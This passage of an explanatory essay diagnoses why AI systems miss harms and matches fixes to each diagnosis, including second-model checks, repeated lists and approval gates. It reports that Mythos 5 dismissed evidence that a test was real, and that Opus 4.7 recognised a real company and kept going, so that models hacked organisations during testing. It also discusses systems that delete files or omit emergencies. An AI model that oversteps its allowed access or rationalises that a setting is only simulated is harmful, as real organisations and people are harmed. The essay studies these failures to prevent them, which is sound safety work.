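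Mythos 5 is the hardest to diagnose. It identified exactly what would make its plan wrong, then dismissed the possibility on poor evidence. A person who did this might be reasoning badly (cold irrationality, in Arpaly's terms) or believing what allowed him to go on (hot irrationality). To help decide between these explanations, researchers could give the model the same ambiguous date in two tasks, one that it could finish only if the setting was simulated and one that it could finish only if the setting was real. If it took the date as proof of a simulation mainly in the first task, its goal was probably influencing its belief. A system with adequate concern for possible victims might also ask for stronger evidence before doing something that would harm them if its belief was mistaken.

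Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It also warns against drawing firm conclusions from the three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison. Outsiders know about the models' beliefs mainly from reasoning text that Anthropic selected and summarised. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) is based on the company's post about the incidents. When it published that post, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

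### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

If the file-cleaning system didn't represent the harm, it needs better information or better training in what the information means. Its tools might show who last used a file, or it might have to search for other copies before deleting the file. System D, for example, would need training in what a dosing instruction is for.

A separate check is more promising if the system represented the harm but didn't use it, or if it can recognise harms but does so unreliably. Shin had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check GPT-4o mini's reports for critical omissions. GPT-4o mini had omitted the emergency in all 24 cases. The second model caught every omission, but it also raised a false alarm on 3 of 24 scans without an emergency. Yuan and colleagues similarly suggest using one step to propose possible dangers and another to verify them. Hägele and colleagues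 found that combining several attempts makes errors less inconsistent. Before deleting any folders, the system could draw up its list several times and remove only those that appear on every list, since averaging can't reverse a deletion.

Reminding a system of a harm does little good if it has already weighed the harm and gone ahead. Its developers would need to change what it gives weight to, and test it on tasks unlike those they trained it on. Until then, they can take away its permission to delete anything without a person's approval.

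When an AI system misses a harm because of a false belief, the first step is to stop causing such beliefs. Anthropic proposes telling models clearly which systems are part of the exercise, checking for internet access before a test begins and monitoring the runs. It also plans more training to address how far Mythos 5 went, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. The extra training seems right, even though Anthropic thinks clearer instructions would probably have kept the models off the internet. Instructions won't always be clear, and in two runs Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on, with no reported excuse.

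A fix can work without showing why the system missed the harm. A second model that checked deletions would catch many of both system A's and system B's, but B would still treat patients as unimportant wherever nobody was checking. Warnings also have a drawback. In *PaSBench-Video* (2026), models that caught more hazards also tended to raise more false alarms (correlation 0.64). If the file-cleaning system asked about every folder, the employee would soon start approving its requests without reading them, and might miss the one about the patient.
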